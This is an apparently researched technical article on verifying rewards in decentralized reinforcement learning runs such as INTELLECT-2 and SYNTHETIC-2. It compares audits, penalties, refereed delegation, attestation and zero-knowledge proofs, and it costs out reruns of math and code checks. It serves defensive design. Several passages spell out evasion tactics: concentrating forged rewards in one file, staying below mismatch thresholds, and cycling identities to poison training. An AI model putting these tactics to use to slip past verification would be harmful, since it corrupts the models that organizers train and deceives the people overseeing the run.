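P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

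If the audit reruns 5 percent of rollouts and a worker forges 50, the chance that all 50 escape is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 7.7 percent, so the audit catches the worker about 92 percent of the time.

The penalty needed to deter forgery depends on how much a worker gains from it. Let g be the gain from a forgery that escapes the audit and F the penalty for one that is caught, and assume that a worker earns nothing from a caught forgery. At a 5 percent audit rate, the worker gains g with probability 0.95 and loses F with probability 0.05, so forging is unprofitable on average when 0.05F > 0.95g, or F > 19g. For any audit rate p, F must exceed g(1 − p)/p. The same threshold applies to a worker that keeps forging until it is caught, because at a 5 percent audit rate an average of 19 forgeries will have escaped by then.

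| Share of rollouts rerun | Chance of catching 10 forgeries | Chance of catching 50 | Chance of catching 100 | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% | 99 times the gain |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | 99.4% | 19 times the gain |
| 10% | 65% | 99.5% | Over 99.9% | 9 times the gain |

This approach is attractive when workers are motivated by money. The trusted nodes do a twentieth of the scoring, and the penalty can be small if cheating only saves the processor time needed to run a test suite. If skipping the tests saves a tenth of a cent, a penalty of two cents is enough. The gain from cheating, and so the penalty needed, is larger if false rewards also increase a worker's pay, for example by getting useless groups past a filter.

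The 92 percent figure assumes that auditors draw each rollout separately. If they draw whole files instead, a forger can put all 50 false rewards in one file, and the chance of catching it falls to 5 percent. Spreading the same sample across every file restores the protection without adding reruns.

Penalties this severe must also allow for honest mistakes. Suppose one in 1,000 honest test results changes on a rerun because the program finished close to its time limit. A worker that submits 20,000 programs will have about 1,000 of them audited and can expect one false accusation. Organizers could spare most honest workers by acting only after a third mismatch. A persistent forger would then get an average of 57 false rewards past the audit instead of 19, and the penalty would have to rise in proportion.

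An audit also needs most of what a full rerun needs. The organizers still have to keep the answers and tests, maintain a sandbox and execute some programs from strangers. Either an audit or a full rerun can be done on isolated machines away from the training cluster. The audit saves processor time, mostly on unit tests. A run with INTELLECT-2's mix of tasks could recheck every mathematics answer and audit only the programs.

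### Attackers who don't mind the penalty

The penalty does not deter a saboteur who is willing to accept it. At a 5 percent audit rate, each identity can submit an average of 19 false rewards before an audit catches one. That is less than half a percent of the 4,096 rollouts in an INTELLECT-2 step, so a saboteur with only one identity would achieve little.

An attacker that is caught can return under a new identity. To match the scale of the attack in Blagoev and colleagues' experiments, it would have to supply a quarter of INTELLECT-2's 512-rollout batches for 20 updates, or 2,560 rollouts. Getting that many forgeries past the audit would use up about 135 identities. At the two-cent penalty that deters cheating for profit, the attacker would lose $2.70 in deposits. The comparison is rough, because the attack in the experiments forged no rewards, but it shows how little protection a deposit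 provides when the organizers set it only high enough to make cheating unprofitable.

To pass the model proof, the saboteur must also generate each rollout with the right model, which probably costs far more than the deposits. Before admitting a worker, INTELLECT-2's software checked the machine's graphics processor, memory, storage and connection, and the worker then had to wait for an invitation from the orchestrator, the program that handed out tasks. The servers that distributed the model accepted traffic only from known workers, and the organizers could block an offender's network address. These measures slow down an attacker, but an evicted machine can still come back with a new cryptographic address and a new internet connection.

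INTELLECT-2's financial penalty may have been close to zero. The coordinating software ran on what Prime Intellect called a protocol testnet. According to *Protocol*, Prime Intellect's public description of the software, workers needed only a minimal amount of "testnet ETH" during the development phase. Testnet ETH is a practice version of the Ethereum cryptocurrency and is not meant to have market value. If the live run used the same deposits, a slashed worker lost little more than its place in the pool. That loss might matter to a volunteer who wanted to contribute, but not to a saboteur with another address ready.

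A probation period would make new identities less useful to attackers. Trusted nodes could recompute every reward for a newcomer's first few thousand rollouts, then check only 5 percent. An attacker would have to contribute thousands of honest rollouts to get an average of 19 false ones through before being caught. The trusted nodes would need spare capacity whenever many workers joined at once, and a patient attacker could still build up several identities and use them together.

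Detection also comes too late for some of the data. INTELLECT-2's trainer waited for validators to accept a file, so if they had audited rewards at that stage, a detected forgery would not have reached the trainer. But files accepted earlier from the same worker would already have shaped the model. The trainer periodically saved its full state, as kevinbdsouza describes, so organizers could return to a point before the worker joined and retrain from there. They would lose all the work since then, including honest workers' contributions. This would rarely be worthwhile for a handful of forgeries, and for a coordinated attack, organizers would first have to find out when it began.

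A worker with many machines could also submit hundreds of false rewards at once. An audit would almost certainly catch some of them, but would leave about 95 percent unexamined. The organizers can prevent most of the harm by holding all the files a worker submits for a given step until the audits finish, and discarding them all if any audit fails.

### SYNTHETIC-2 and Prime Intellect's later runs

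Two months after INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect tested its checks on a larger pool of contributors in SYNTHETIC-2, which generated a dataset rather than training a model. Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) reports that 1,253 GPUs took part and produced four million samples in mathematics, programming, puzzles and tasks with strict formatting instructions. The largest model, DeepSeek-R1-0528, didn't fit on a single machine, so groups of machines each ran some of its layers and passed the activations along.

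This complicated the model proof, because any machine in a group could have been used to cheat. If the last machine's proof passed, validators accepted the whole group's work. If it failed, they replayed the computation one machine at a time and slashed the first whose result was wrong. A new check also detected tampering with the random choice of tokens. Verification used about one twenty-fifth of the computing resources needed to generate the text again.

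Prime Intellect counted 37 slashes as false positives, or 0.000925 percent of the four million samples. That is a very low rate for a check that has to tolerate differences between many kinds of hardware. It looks less negligible to participants, because 37 slashes among 1,253 graphics processors is one for every 34, although the same machine may account for several. The figure measures only false accusations, not undetected cheating.

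The checks covered the model's computation and its choice of tokens. Prime Intellect does not describe any check of the rewards, although the dataset depends on them in two ways. One subset contains only DeepSeek-R1-0528 answers that Prime Intellect calls "verified", meaning that they earned a reward of 1, or more than 0.7 on tasks with partial credit. Another subset rates each problem's difficulty by how often three smaller models solved it. A false reward could therefore put a wrong answer among the verified ones or make a hard problem look easy, even if every model proof was valid. The low false-positive rate is evidence for the model proof but doesn't show whether workers can safely score themselves.

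In the same announcement, Prime Intellect said its next step was another distributed reinforcement learning run, and that it wanted to add multi-turn tasks with tools for a model named INTELLECT-3. Its software then moved away from outside contributors. The company last updated the protocol that coordinated them on 23 July 2025, according to its public list of code projects, and archived the code on 27 January 2026, according to its *Prime Protocol Development Setup*. In September 2025, *PRIME-RL*, the company's description of its training software, still advertised "asynchronous training in decentralized settings". By March 2026, Prime Intellect had replaced this phrase with "asynchronous agentic RL training at scale", and the description did not mention untrusted workers or TOPLOC.

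Scoring also moved to a central orchestrator in the 2026 version that Prime Intellect describes. The orchestrator runs the environments and computes the advantages, and the inference machines only generate text. Together these changes suggest that Prime Intellect's later training, including INTELLECT-3, relied on machines under its own control, although none of them is direct evidence about that model's workers. Prime Intellect doesn't attribute the move to forged rewards. Tool use may be reason enough for it, since the orchestrator has to pass messages between the model and the environment throughout the task and can score the result when the task ends.

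## The case for proving or attesting a score instead of rerunning it

Trusted nodes need little compute to audit a sample of rewards when the reward check is an answer match or a test suite, but far more when it is a language model as large as the one in training. At a compute ratio of 1, even a 5 percent audit would add 22.5 percent to the compute that the organizers of a run like INTELLECT-2 use for training, and it would leave 95 percent of the rewards unchecked.

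The worker can instead run the reward check and send evidence that it did so correctly. If the evidence is hard to fake and quick to examine, a small trusted node can verify every reward, even if it lacks the computing power to run the check itself. Refereed delegation, hardware attestation, zero-knowledge proofs and model proofs might all supply such evidence. Most published measurements of these methods concern text generation, in which the model runs again for every token. A reward model reads a finished text once, so the amount of computation differs considerably.

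### Two workers and a referee

Refereed delegation gives the same task to two workers. If they report different results, a referee finds the first step where their computations diverged and recomputes only that step. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapted the idea to neural networks for Gensyn. A network runs as a fixed sequence of operators, such as matrix multiplications, that each turn arrays of numbers into new arrays. In a dispute over a reward model's score, the referee would recompute only the first operator where the two workers' results differ.

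1. Both workers run the reward model on the same rollout and report the score. If the scores match, the referee accepts them.
2. If they differ, each worker sends a list of hashes (short fingerprints of data), one for each operator with its inputs and outputs.
3. The referee finds the first entry on which the lists differ. The workers agree on everything before it.
4. Both workers reveal the details of that entry. If they disagree about which operator belongs there, the referee looks it up in the model's definition. If they disagree about an input, the referee traces it back to the original weights or to an earlier output that both accepted.
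5. If they disagree only about the output, the referee runs that one operator. This takes about a hundredth of the compute needed to run the model.

The procedure guarantees the right result if at least one worker is honest. If both are dishonest and report the same false score, no dispute arises. If an attacker controls a quarter of the workers and the organizers pair workers at random, one pair in 16 will consist of two of the attacker's machines. Together, these pairs could forge about 256 of the 4,096 rewards in an INTELLECT-2 step. Adding a third worker to every task would reduce this to about 64 but use 50% more compute. Organizers could also put a trusted node in some of the pairs without telling the other worker, as a random audit.

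Honest workers must also get results that are identical to the last bit. Different graphics processors normally don't, because they add numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding. Arun and colleagues wrote RepOps, a library of operators that fixes the order. On A100 processors, it increased the time to run a model with 1 billion parameters by 58 percent and one with 8 billion by 98 percent. Two workers scoring a rollout with the larger model would therefore use about four times the compute of one ordinary run. The multiple would probably be higher when compared with the 16-bit arithmetic that most generation software uses, which is faster than the 32-bit arithmetic used in this comparison.

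The 2025 version ran on a single GPU. According to Gensyn's documentation, its current software splits models of up to 72 billion parameters across several GPUs and still gives identical results. But workers must run the same release. Version 0.8.0 changed the attention calculation for texts longer than 256 tokens, so two honest workers on different versions could end up in a dispute.

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) accepts results that differ slightly, within ranges the researchers set by measuring how much each operator's output varies between four types of GPU. A worker posts a result, which becomes final unless somebody challenges it in time. A dispute again narrows to one operator. The referee can then check whether the output's error is larger than rounding could cause, or ask a small committee to vote, which works if most of its members are honest. The system slowed an 8-billion-parameter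 model by 0.3 percent. None of the researchers' attacks succeeded against the measured ranges, while up to 2.4 percent succeeded against the looser rounding limits.

That 0.3 percent doesn't include the work of the challenger, who has to rerun the whole model to find an error. The tolerance could also be a problem for rewards. When the scores in a group are nearly equal, the group advantage magnifies small differences, so a worker might shift a score enough to meaningfully change the advantage while staying within the permitted range.

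Verde and TAO cover scores computed by neural networks. Verde builds on 2013 work by Canetti, Riva and Rothblum that dealt with ordinary CPU programs, so a referee could in principle settle a disputed unit-test run too. The tests would have to behave identically on both machines, so any limit on how long they run would have to be set in instructions rather than seconds.

### Attestation by the processor

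A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read or alter. Its hardware encrypts the memory and, when a program starts, signs the program's fingerprint with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A remote party can check this signed statement, called an attestation, to learn which program is running. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a system in which Intel's technology protects the CPU and NVIDIA's extends the protection to the GPUs and the links between them.

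To attest rewards, the organizers would publish a reward program and its fingerprint. A worker would start the program in the protected environment, and the program would create a signing key and include the public half in the attestation. The program would then sign each reward together with hashes of the rollout and the task data. A trusted node would check one attestation per session and one signature per reward, which takes almost no compute. The organizers could also encrypt the answer key so that only the protected program could read it, whereas in the other designs a worker needs a readable answer key to score anything.

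Attestation works for both unit tests, which need only a protected CPU, and large reward models, which also need a protected GPU. Unit tests still need a sandbox inside the protected environment. If a hostile program escaped the sandbox and stole the signing key, its owner could sign any reward.

The measured overhead varies. On a machine with eight B200 GPUs, Asad and Grunseid found that protection reduced generation throughput by 1 to 3 percent with well-configured software and by 30 to 40 percent with standard software. On the older H100, *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) found a loss of 4 to 8 percent, while *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports delays 21 to 30 percent longer. Much of the variation comes from communication. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, calculations ran at normal speed under protection, but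 each instruction to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer, which adds up when software sends many small instructions.

The 1 to 3 percent figure may be too low for a reward model. Asad and Grunseid traced some of the large penalties to workloads that read long texts and write short ones, and a reward model reads an entire rollout to produce one number. However, the overhead arises mainly when several GPUs exchange data, so a reward model that fits on one GPU would probably lose little speed. Attestation itself adds almost no overhead in normal operation. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that its attestation layer caused no slowdown beyond that of the protected machine.

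Attestation requires the organizers to trust the chip manufacturers and the security of their hardware. In 2025, researchers published physical attacks that weakened attestation on widely used server processors. These attacks are a bigger problem in a decentralized network than in a commercial cloud, because the person with physical access is the worker, whom the organizers have no reason to trust. The organizers could accept attestations only from established data centres and also rerun a small sample of rewards. That would exclude many volunteers, but the hardware requirement already excludes many. Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production* points out that most GPUs lack the protections needed for attestation, and Prime Intellect's SYNTHETIC-2 drew on many consumer graphics cards.

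### Proving a network's output

A zero-knowledge proof lets a worker show that it carried out a computation without the verifier repeating it. The proof can also hide the model and the data. The organizers first publish a commitment to the reward model's weights, a short fingerprint that ties every later proof to those weights. The worker then expresses the model's calculations as equations over whole numbers.

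*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how the main parts of such a proof work. Each entry in a matrix product is a long sum. A procedure called sumcheck verifies a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n short rounds, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20. In each round, the verifier sends a random challenge, which a worker with a false claim is very unlikely to pass. Exponentials and similar functions are awkward to write as sums, so the worker instead proves that every input-output pair it used appears in a table the parties fixed beforehand.

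The verifier of a proof relies on cryptographic assumptions and doesn't have to trust the worker or a chip manufacturer. The drawback is that the worker needs a lot of computation to produce the proof. The proof's equations use numbers up to 256 bits wide, whereas GPUs are fastest with 8- and 16-bit numbers, and the proof must account for every intermediate value in the network. Xia and colleagues report in their survey that zkLLM took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a 13-billion-parameter model's pass over 2,048 tokens.

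*DiFR* (2025) repeats a calculation by Ong and colleagues that a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days to prove, assuming a separate 803-second proof for each token. A reward model needs only one pass to score an answer, so its score needs only one such proof, which would take about 13 minutes. If the organizers don't retrain the reward model, one commitment to its weights can also serve the whole run, whereas the model in training would need a new commitment after every update.

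Thirteen minutes is still far too long, at more than a thousand times the time needed to rerun the model. By the operation count used earlier, running the 13-billion-parameter model on 2,048 tokens takes about 5.3 × 10¹³ operations, or half a second on an A100 at a third of its peak speed. If INTELLECT-2 had scored 4,096 rollouts of this length with such a model in each 21-minute step, two trusted A100s could have recomputed all the scores, while workers would have needed about 2,600 A100s to prove them.

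Checking the proofs might not save the trusted nodes time either. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), verifying a zkLLM proof for a 7-billion-parameter model took 2.36 seconds. An A100 could run a model of that size on 2,048 tokens in about 0.3 seconds. Proofs are more useful to a verifier that has no suitable GPU or isn't allowed to see the weights.

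Newer systems are faster. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that proving 512 tokens takes from 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters to 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. Longer texts are harder, because in models of about 1 billion parameters more than half of the proving time is spent on a part of attention where the work grows with the square of the text's length. *NanoZK* (2026) proposes a separate proof for each layer of the network so that many machines can work at once, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total work.

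Xia and colleagues also list a much faster result from a company's blog, which they note has not been peer-reviewed. The company claims to prove 53 tokens per second from a 31-billion-parameter model on one H100. At that rate, proving a judge's 6,000-token verdict would take less than two minutes, and the usual objection that proofs require too much computation would be much weaker.

Another method needs less computation but gives up part of the cryptographic guarantee. *Towards Verifiable AI* describes a protocol in which the worker commits to all the network's internal values, then reveals the values along one path through the network. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds and verification took 12.4 milliseconds, but the security depends on additional assumptions about how the network behaves.

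These systems prove neural network computations, not test-suite runs. Proof systems for general programs exist, but a proof of a unit-test run would have to cover the language interpreter as well as the submitted program. A trusted node could simply run the tests instead.

### Model proofs on the reward model

To prove that it ran the reward model on a rollout, a worker could attach the kind of model proof that grail and INTELLECT-2 use for generation. A validator checks the proof by running the reward model on the same text and comparing the internal activations. But that run also produces the score, so the validator has done a full rerun and doesn't need the worker's score.

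Model proofs save compute on generated text because a validator can check in one pass what took thousands of passes to write. The same saving applies to an AI judge that writes out its reasoning before giving a grade. Gensyn proposes a similar one-pass check for Verde, so the second worker would not have to generate the verdict again.

The table compares the techniques for a reward model that reads a rollout once. The unit is one ordinary run of the reward model.

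| Technique | Workers' compute | Trusted nodes' compute | What the organizers rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun on a trusted node | 0 | 1 | Their own machine |
| Refereed delegation with RepOps | About 4 | Almost 0, or about 0.01 in a dispute | One honest worker in each pair |
| Attestation | About 1.01 to 1.7 | Almost 0 | Chip manufacturers and hardware that resists its owner |
| Zero-knowledge proof with zkLLM | More than 1,000 | 1 or more | Cryptographic assumptions |
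| Model proof | About 1 | 1 | Their own machine |

For this kind of check, only refereed delegation and attestation reduce the trusted nodes' work without overburdening the workers. An attacker with many machines could exploit a weakness in refereed delegation, and one with physical access to a machine could exploit a weakness in attestation. For a judge that writes thousands of tokens, a model proof may be better because it reduces the trusted nodes' work without requiring trust in a second worker or a chip manufacturer.

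### A correct computation on false inputs

All this evidence is about the computation, not its inputs. If a dishonest node in SAPO broadcast a false reference answer, a proof or attestation of the reward check that used it would still be valid.

Gensyn's software for reproducible inference issues a receipt that ties together hashes of the model, the prompt, the settings and the output. Ortega, Decker and Boneville say in *Introducing REE* that a receipt doesn't show whether the prompt was truthful or a benchmark well designed. The receipt alone also doesn't prove that the model produced the output, because anyone can compute consistent hashes for an invented one. A verifier has to run the model again to be sure.

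Organizers can detect false task data by comparing the hashes in the evidence with those of their own answer key, tests, reward model and grading instructions. If an AI judge's output is partly random, they also have to control the random seed. Otherwise a worker could run the judge repeatedly and submit the most favourable verdict, with valid evidence for it. If the judge passes a bad answer 5 percent of the time, 20 attempts give the worker a 64 percent chance of at least one pass. Drawing the seed from public randomness after the worker submits the rollout would prevent this.

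Hashes can't authenticate material that only the worker has seen, such as the result of a web search. Gensyn's documentation advises developers to record what each tool returned, because a receipt doesn't show that the tool's data were accurate or unaltered.

### Use in live networks

Gensyn has come closest to using refereed delegation for rewards. It has deployed Verde in Judge, a system that uses a language model to settle bets. *Introducing Judge* describes a game in which models from RL Swarm, Gensyn's public reinforcement learning network, bet on the answer to a reasoning problem as evidence appears. Early correct bets pay more. The judge decides which answer wins, and a referee can resolve disagreements between the providers running the judge. Gensyn doesn't describe using these verdicts as training rewards, and its *RL Swarm (Paused)* lists no official swarms in operation.

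INTELLECT-2 and grail applied model proofs only to the generated text. No live decentralized reinforcement learning run appears to use any of these techniques to verify its rewards. There was little reason to try them, since the existing runs mostly scored mathematics, where rerunning the reward check takes less compute than proving or attesting the result.

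## What it costs to rerun math and code checks, and whether the results agree

Rerunning a math check takes a fraction of a second on one core of an ordinary processor. Running a set of unit tests takes about 140 times as long, according to measurements in *AceReason-Nemotron* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Because of this gap, the researchers trained their 7- and 14-billion-parameter models on mathematics first and programming afterwards instead of mixing the two. Both checks still take little computation compared with generating a long rollout on a large model, though for code this depends on the tests and the size of the model. Two machines that both run the code tests correctly sometimes get different results.

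### What the two checks do

If the answer key is 1/2 and the model's boxed final answer is 0.5, comparing the two strings would mark the answer wrong. *Math Verify*, an open-source checking tool, avoids this by finding the final answer in the text, converting it into an expression for SymPy (a Python library for algebra), and comparing that expression with the key. Simplifying an awkward expression can take a very long time, so the check needs a time limit. In Prime Intellect's *math rubric*, the default limit is 5 seconds, and an answer that takes longer to check gets a reward of 0.

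A programming exercise takes more work.

1. The trusted node starts a sandbox with limits on memory and running time.
2. It extracts the program from the model's answer and loads it into the sandbox.
3. It runs the program on each test input and stops any run that exceeds the limit.
4. It compares the outputs with the expected ones and combines the results into a reward.

The time limit often depends on the problem. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) describes a limit of three times the running time of a reference solution, kept between 10 and 30 seconds. If the reward is all or nothing, as in INTELLECT-2, the trusted node can stop at the first failed test, which saves time on wrong programs.

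### The bill for 4,096 rollouts

Chen, Yang and colleagues ran their checks in 64 parallel processes. Checking 1,024 answers took an average of 3.9 seconds for mathematics and 552.4 seconds for code, so each mathematics answer occupied one process for about 0.24 seconds and each code answer for about 34.5 seconds. If each process had its own core, these figures are also core-seconds. They probably overstate the work a little, because processes that finish early may have to wait for the slowest one.

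*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng et al., 2026) reports a lower figure for code, based on timing correct human-written Python solutions to 1,000 competition problems. Each problem had about 107 tests, which took an average of 0.088 seconds each, or 9.4 seconds for the whole set. Much of that time was probably spent starting Python, since half of the tests took 0.065 seconds or less. Programs written by a model can be slower than good human solutions, and some run until they hit the time limit, so the earlier, higher figure is safer for planning.

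With INTELLECT-2's mix of tasks, a step of 4,096 rollouts contains about 370 programs and 3,726 math answers. At the higher figure, checking the programs takes about 12,800 core-seconds, or 93 percent of the total, and checking the math answers takes about 900.

To compare this with the cost of generation, suppose an A100 averages a tenth of its peak speed and costs 40 times as much per hour as a processor core, for example $2 versus 5 cents. It would generate the 6,000-token reference rollout in about 12 seconds, which would cost as much as 480 core-seconds.

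| 4,096 rollouts | Core-seconds to check | Time on 64 cores | Cost relative to generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All mathematics | 1,000 | 16 seconds | 0.05% |
| 9% code, as in INTELLECT-2 | 13,700 | 3.6 minutes | 0.7% |
| All code | 141,000 | 37 minutes | 7% |

If a GPU-hour cost only as much as 20 CPU core-hours, the percentages would double. In a volunteer network, the organizers pay for training but not for generation, so rerunning checks takes a larger share of their budget. At INTELLECT-2's ratio of generation to training compute, rerunning every check would have added about 3 percent to the cost of training. In a run with only programming tasks, it would add about 32 percent, or 1.6 percent if only 5 percent of the programs were audited.

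Rescoring would also have been fast enough. In INTELLECT-2, 64 cores could have rescored the whole batch in under four minutes of a 21-minute training step. If all the tasks had been programming tasks, keeping up would have required about 112 cores, which a single large server can provide. The trusted nodes could also have started before the batch was full. In the main run, it took about 29 minutes after sending out new weights to collect enough verified rollouts, and the files arrived throughout that time.

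These figures weaken one argument for letting workers score their own output. In a run like INTELLECT-2, this would save the organizers at most a few core-hours per step, and they would have to accept rewards they could not confirm.

### Where tests stop being cheap

A test suite takes the same time to run whether a large or a small model wrote the program, but a small model generates the program with much less compute. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the size in grail's live run, the reference rollout would take about a twentieth of the compute. On the same assumptions, running the tests would cost about 1.5 times as much as generating the program, so trusted nodes that rerun every test could spend more than the workers do. Checking math answers would still cost only about 1 percent as much as generating them.

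Scoring takes up a smaller share of the total time when rollouts are longer. In *Dockerless* (2026), a model spent an average of 2,308 seconds working in a software repository, and scoring the result added 41 to 180 seconds, depending on the method.

Better tests also take longer to run. Chambon and colleagues added about 119 tests per problem to catch more wrong programs, and about 119 more with larger inputs to reward fast programs. The first set added 16 seconds and the second added 40. Running all three sets on one correct program takes about 65 seconds, seven times as long as the original set alone.

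Rewards for speed take even more computing resources to check, because the machine has to measure the program under controlled conditions. *AutoVecCoder* (2026) describes training a model to write code that uses a processor's vector instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers at once. The scoring system compiles each program, then allows up to 20 seconds to test whether it is correct and up to 150 seconds to measure its speed, which is averaged over three runs. The system reserves 64 physical cores and ties each evaluation to one of them, so that other tasks don't disturb the timing. An organizer therefore can't run these checks on just any idle processor.

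A slow check doesn't always slow down training. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), a model with 35 billion parameters writes programs and the material a verifier needs to prove them correct. The verifier has a time limit of 30 seconds for programs in one language and 90 seconds for those in another. A training step takes about an hour, of which updating the model takes just over half and generation about a third. All reward computation fits into the remaining time, and the verifier runs while the model is still generating. The system also stores results, so it verifies each distinct program only once per step. Trusted nodes could reuse unit test results in the same way, as long as the tests always give the same result for the same program.

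Grail's most demanding tasks need a GPU for scoring. In April 2026, one-covenant listed writing Triton kernels as the network's default task. These kernels are small GPU programs written in the Triton language. A validator checks each kernel by compiling it and testing it on a GPU. The repository recommends three GPUs for these tasks: one to generate text, one to compute model proofs, and an A100- or H100-class GPU to evaluate kernels. One GPU is enough for mathematics, logic puzzles and simple Python exercises.

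A kernel evaluation that occupied an A100 GPU for 10 seconds would cost almost as much as generating the 6,000-token reference rollout, and far more than generating it with a small model. Rechecking only a sample of these evaluations therefore saves a meaningful amount of money, unlike with mathematics. The network uses one kind of task at a time, so the organizers could also return to mathematics without changing the rest of the system.

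### Why honest results differ

The result of a unit test with a time limit depends partly on the speed of the machine. Chambon and colleagues took programs written by one of their models and applied different time limits to the same runs. They found that 44.2 percent of the programs passed with a limit of 10 seconds, 43.6 percent with 5 seconds, and 40.1 percent with 1 second.

From these numbers, we can roughly estimate how often a slow worker and a fast trusted node would disagree. On a machine that runs at half the speed, a 10-second limit has the same effect as a 5-second limit on the faster one, so about 6 in 1,000 programs would fail on the slow machine and pass on the fast one. At a tenth of the speed, which an overloaded machine can easily drop to, the number rises to 41 in 1,000. With a 1-second limit, halving the speed changes the result for 29 in 1,000, because far more programs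 finish close to the limit.

If the reward depends on how fast a program runs, two machines will rarely agree on it. Chambon and colleagues reran unchanged programs on the machines that were also generating text, and ranked their speed against human solutions. The ranking moved by 41 percentage points on average. They got usable measurements only on a separate cluster that isolated each run, and even there they had to correct for changes in the cluster's state over time. A worker's home computer can't reproduce such a score, so comparing the reported reward with a rerun wouldn't show whether the worker was honest.

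Some programs also behave differently from one run to the next on the same machine. A program may use random numbers without fixing the seed. By default, Python changes the order in which it lists a set of words each time it starts, so a program that prints such a set can pass a test on one run and fail it on the next. Programmers call tests flaky if they pass on some runs and fail on others with the same code. Memory limits can also change the result. Chen, Cheang and Patel point out that a program that creates a million files can exhaust its sandbox's memory, depending on how much the machine allows.

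Math checks are more consistent, but their results depend on software versions. Chen, Yang and colleagues used SymPy 1.12 with ANTLR 4.11.1, the library that parses the expressions, and call this combination crucial for judging whether two expressions are equal. An honest worker with a newer version might reject an answer that the trusted node accepts.

GPU kernels have all of these problems. For example, an A100 has less fast on-chip memory than an H100, so a kernel that needs more than the A100 has would fail there and could pass on the H100. Both GPUs belong to the class that one-covenant recommends.

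### How many mismatches to allow

Suppose an honest worker's results differ from the rerun for 0.5 percent of programs, about the rate for a machine running at half speed under a 10-second limit. If the trusted nodes rerun 200 of that worker's programs, the chance of at least one mismatch is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or 63 percent. If INTELLECT-2's organizers had rerun unit tests and evicted workers after a single mismatch, they would soon have lost most of their honest workers.

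A threshold protects honest workers, but a forger who stays below it can still get through. The table shows how often an honest worker would reach different thresholds in 200 reruns, assuming the same mismatch rate of 0.5 percent.

| Share of rewards forged | At least 1 mismatch | At least 3 | At least 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 8% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 95% | 58% | 18% |
| 5% | Over 99.9% | 99.9% | 99% |

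With a threshold of five, the audit catches almost everyone who forges 5 percent of rewards, but fewer than a fifth of those who forge 1 percent. Even this threshold would wrongly flag about 7 percent of honest workers at least once over 20 such audits. The table's figures are based on the same mismatch rate for every honest worker. In practice, a few slow machines would produce most of the mismatches and reach any threshold long before the rest.

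The direction of a mismatch helps distinguish slow machines from cheating workers. A slow machine fails programs that the trusted node passes, but it rarely passes programs that the trusted node fails, unless the trusted node is overloaded. A worker who wants credit for wrong answers produces this rarer mismatch, so the organizers can tolerate fewer false passes than false failures. A saboteur could still mark some correct programs as wrong without exceeding the higher limit.

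Organizers can also reduce honest mismatches by requiring every machine to use the same container image, a packaged copy of all the software the check needs. This keeps library versions and settings such as Python's ordering of sets the same, but a slow machine may still exceed the time limit. Counting processor time instead of clock time excludes delays caused by other tasks, but an old processor still takes longer than a new one. A generous time limit helps with both problems, but it means waiting longer for programs that never finish.

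Repeated runs reveal flaky tests. When the trusted node's result differs from the worker's, the node can run the program three more times and count the mismatch only if its own result stays the same. If 0.5 percent of results differ, this adds 1.5 percent to the number of reruns. If the trusted node's own results vary, the organizers should stop using that test, since no worker can be expected to match it.

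Some checks fail for reasons unrelated to the program being tested. *Train What You Deploy* (2026) reports that 5.9 percent of 14,601 tasks failed a test of their own starting conditions before training began. The system excludes such tasks, and if a starting test fails during training, it discards the rollout instead of giving it a reward of 0. For programming exercises, trusted nodes could occasionally run a known correct solution. If that solution fails, something is wrong with the machine or the tests, and the worker shouldn't be blamed.

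Training doesn't require the original and recomputed rewards to agree if the trainer uses only the recomputed ones. Mismatches then affect only pay, which organizers can settle more leniently, for example by withholding it for the disputed rollouts. This is the best choice wherever trusted nodes have enough compute to rerun every check, as they do for mathematics and, for large models, most unit tests.

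Trusted results still contain some noise, which the group advantage can amplify. If the trusted node has a 0.5 percent chance of wrongly failing each program in a group of 16 correct ones, the chance of at least one false failure is 1 − 0.995¹⁶, or about 8 percent. If exactly one program fails, it receives an advantage of −3.87, which does the same harm as a forged failure in a group of correct answers. Running every failed program in an otherwise successful group a second time would remove most of these errors and take little extra compute.

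### Running strangers' code on trusted machines

An ordinary container gives a trusted node only limited protection against the programs it reruns. According to Google's *High-Performance Distributed RL on GKE Standard*, a guide to training on the company's cloud, such containers share the kernel (the core of the operating system) with the machine they run on, so one vulnerability can expose the whole machine. Even without escaping the container, a hostile program may be able to get the machine's access credentials from the cloud provider's metadata server and use them elsewhere.

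A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a program that takes over that kernel must still break out of the virtual machine. Chen, Cheang and Patel describe sandboxes ranging from lightweight virtual machines, such as Firecracker, to full ones. Whichever they use, the organizers can block network access and run the sandboxes on machines that hold no model weights or credentials. These restrictions would not have interfered with INTELLECT-2's exercises, which needed only a program and some test inputs.

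Most of the extra time goes to starting a fresh sandbox for each program. A two-second start would add about 6 percent to a 34.5-second check and about 21 percent to a 9.4-second one. For the 370 programs in an INTELLECT-2 step, it would add about 12 seconds on 64 cores. Starting many sandboxes at once is harder. Google reports that creating a new container for each of hundreds of parallel tasks overloads the software that manages the cluster. When Chen, Cheang and Patel tried to run 960 rollouts at once, some sandboxes took an hour to start because of a limit on their account, which the provider fixed by raising the limit. Trusted nodes that only rerun tests need far fewer sandboxes at once, because they can score 64 programs at a time and queue the rest.

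Math checks process text that an attacker can choose, although they don't execute submitted programs. An earlier version of verl, an open-source reinforcement learning library, ran these checks with the time limit switched off, so a hostile answer could make a check hang. A later code change moved each check into a separate process and added a 30-second limit as a backup.

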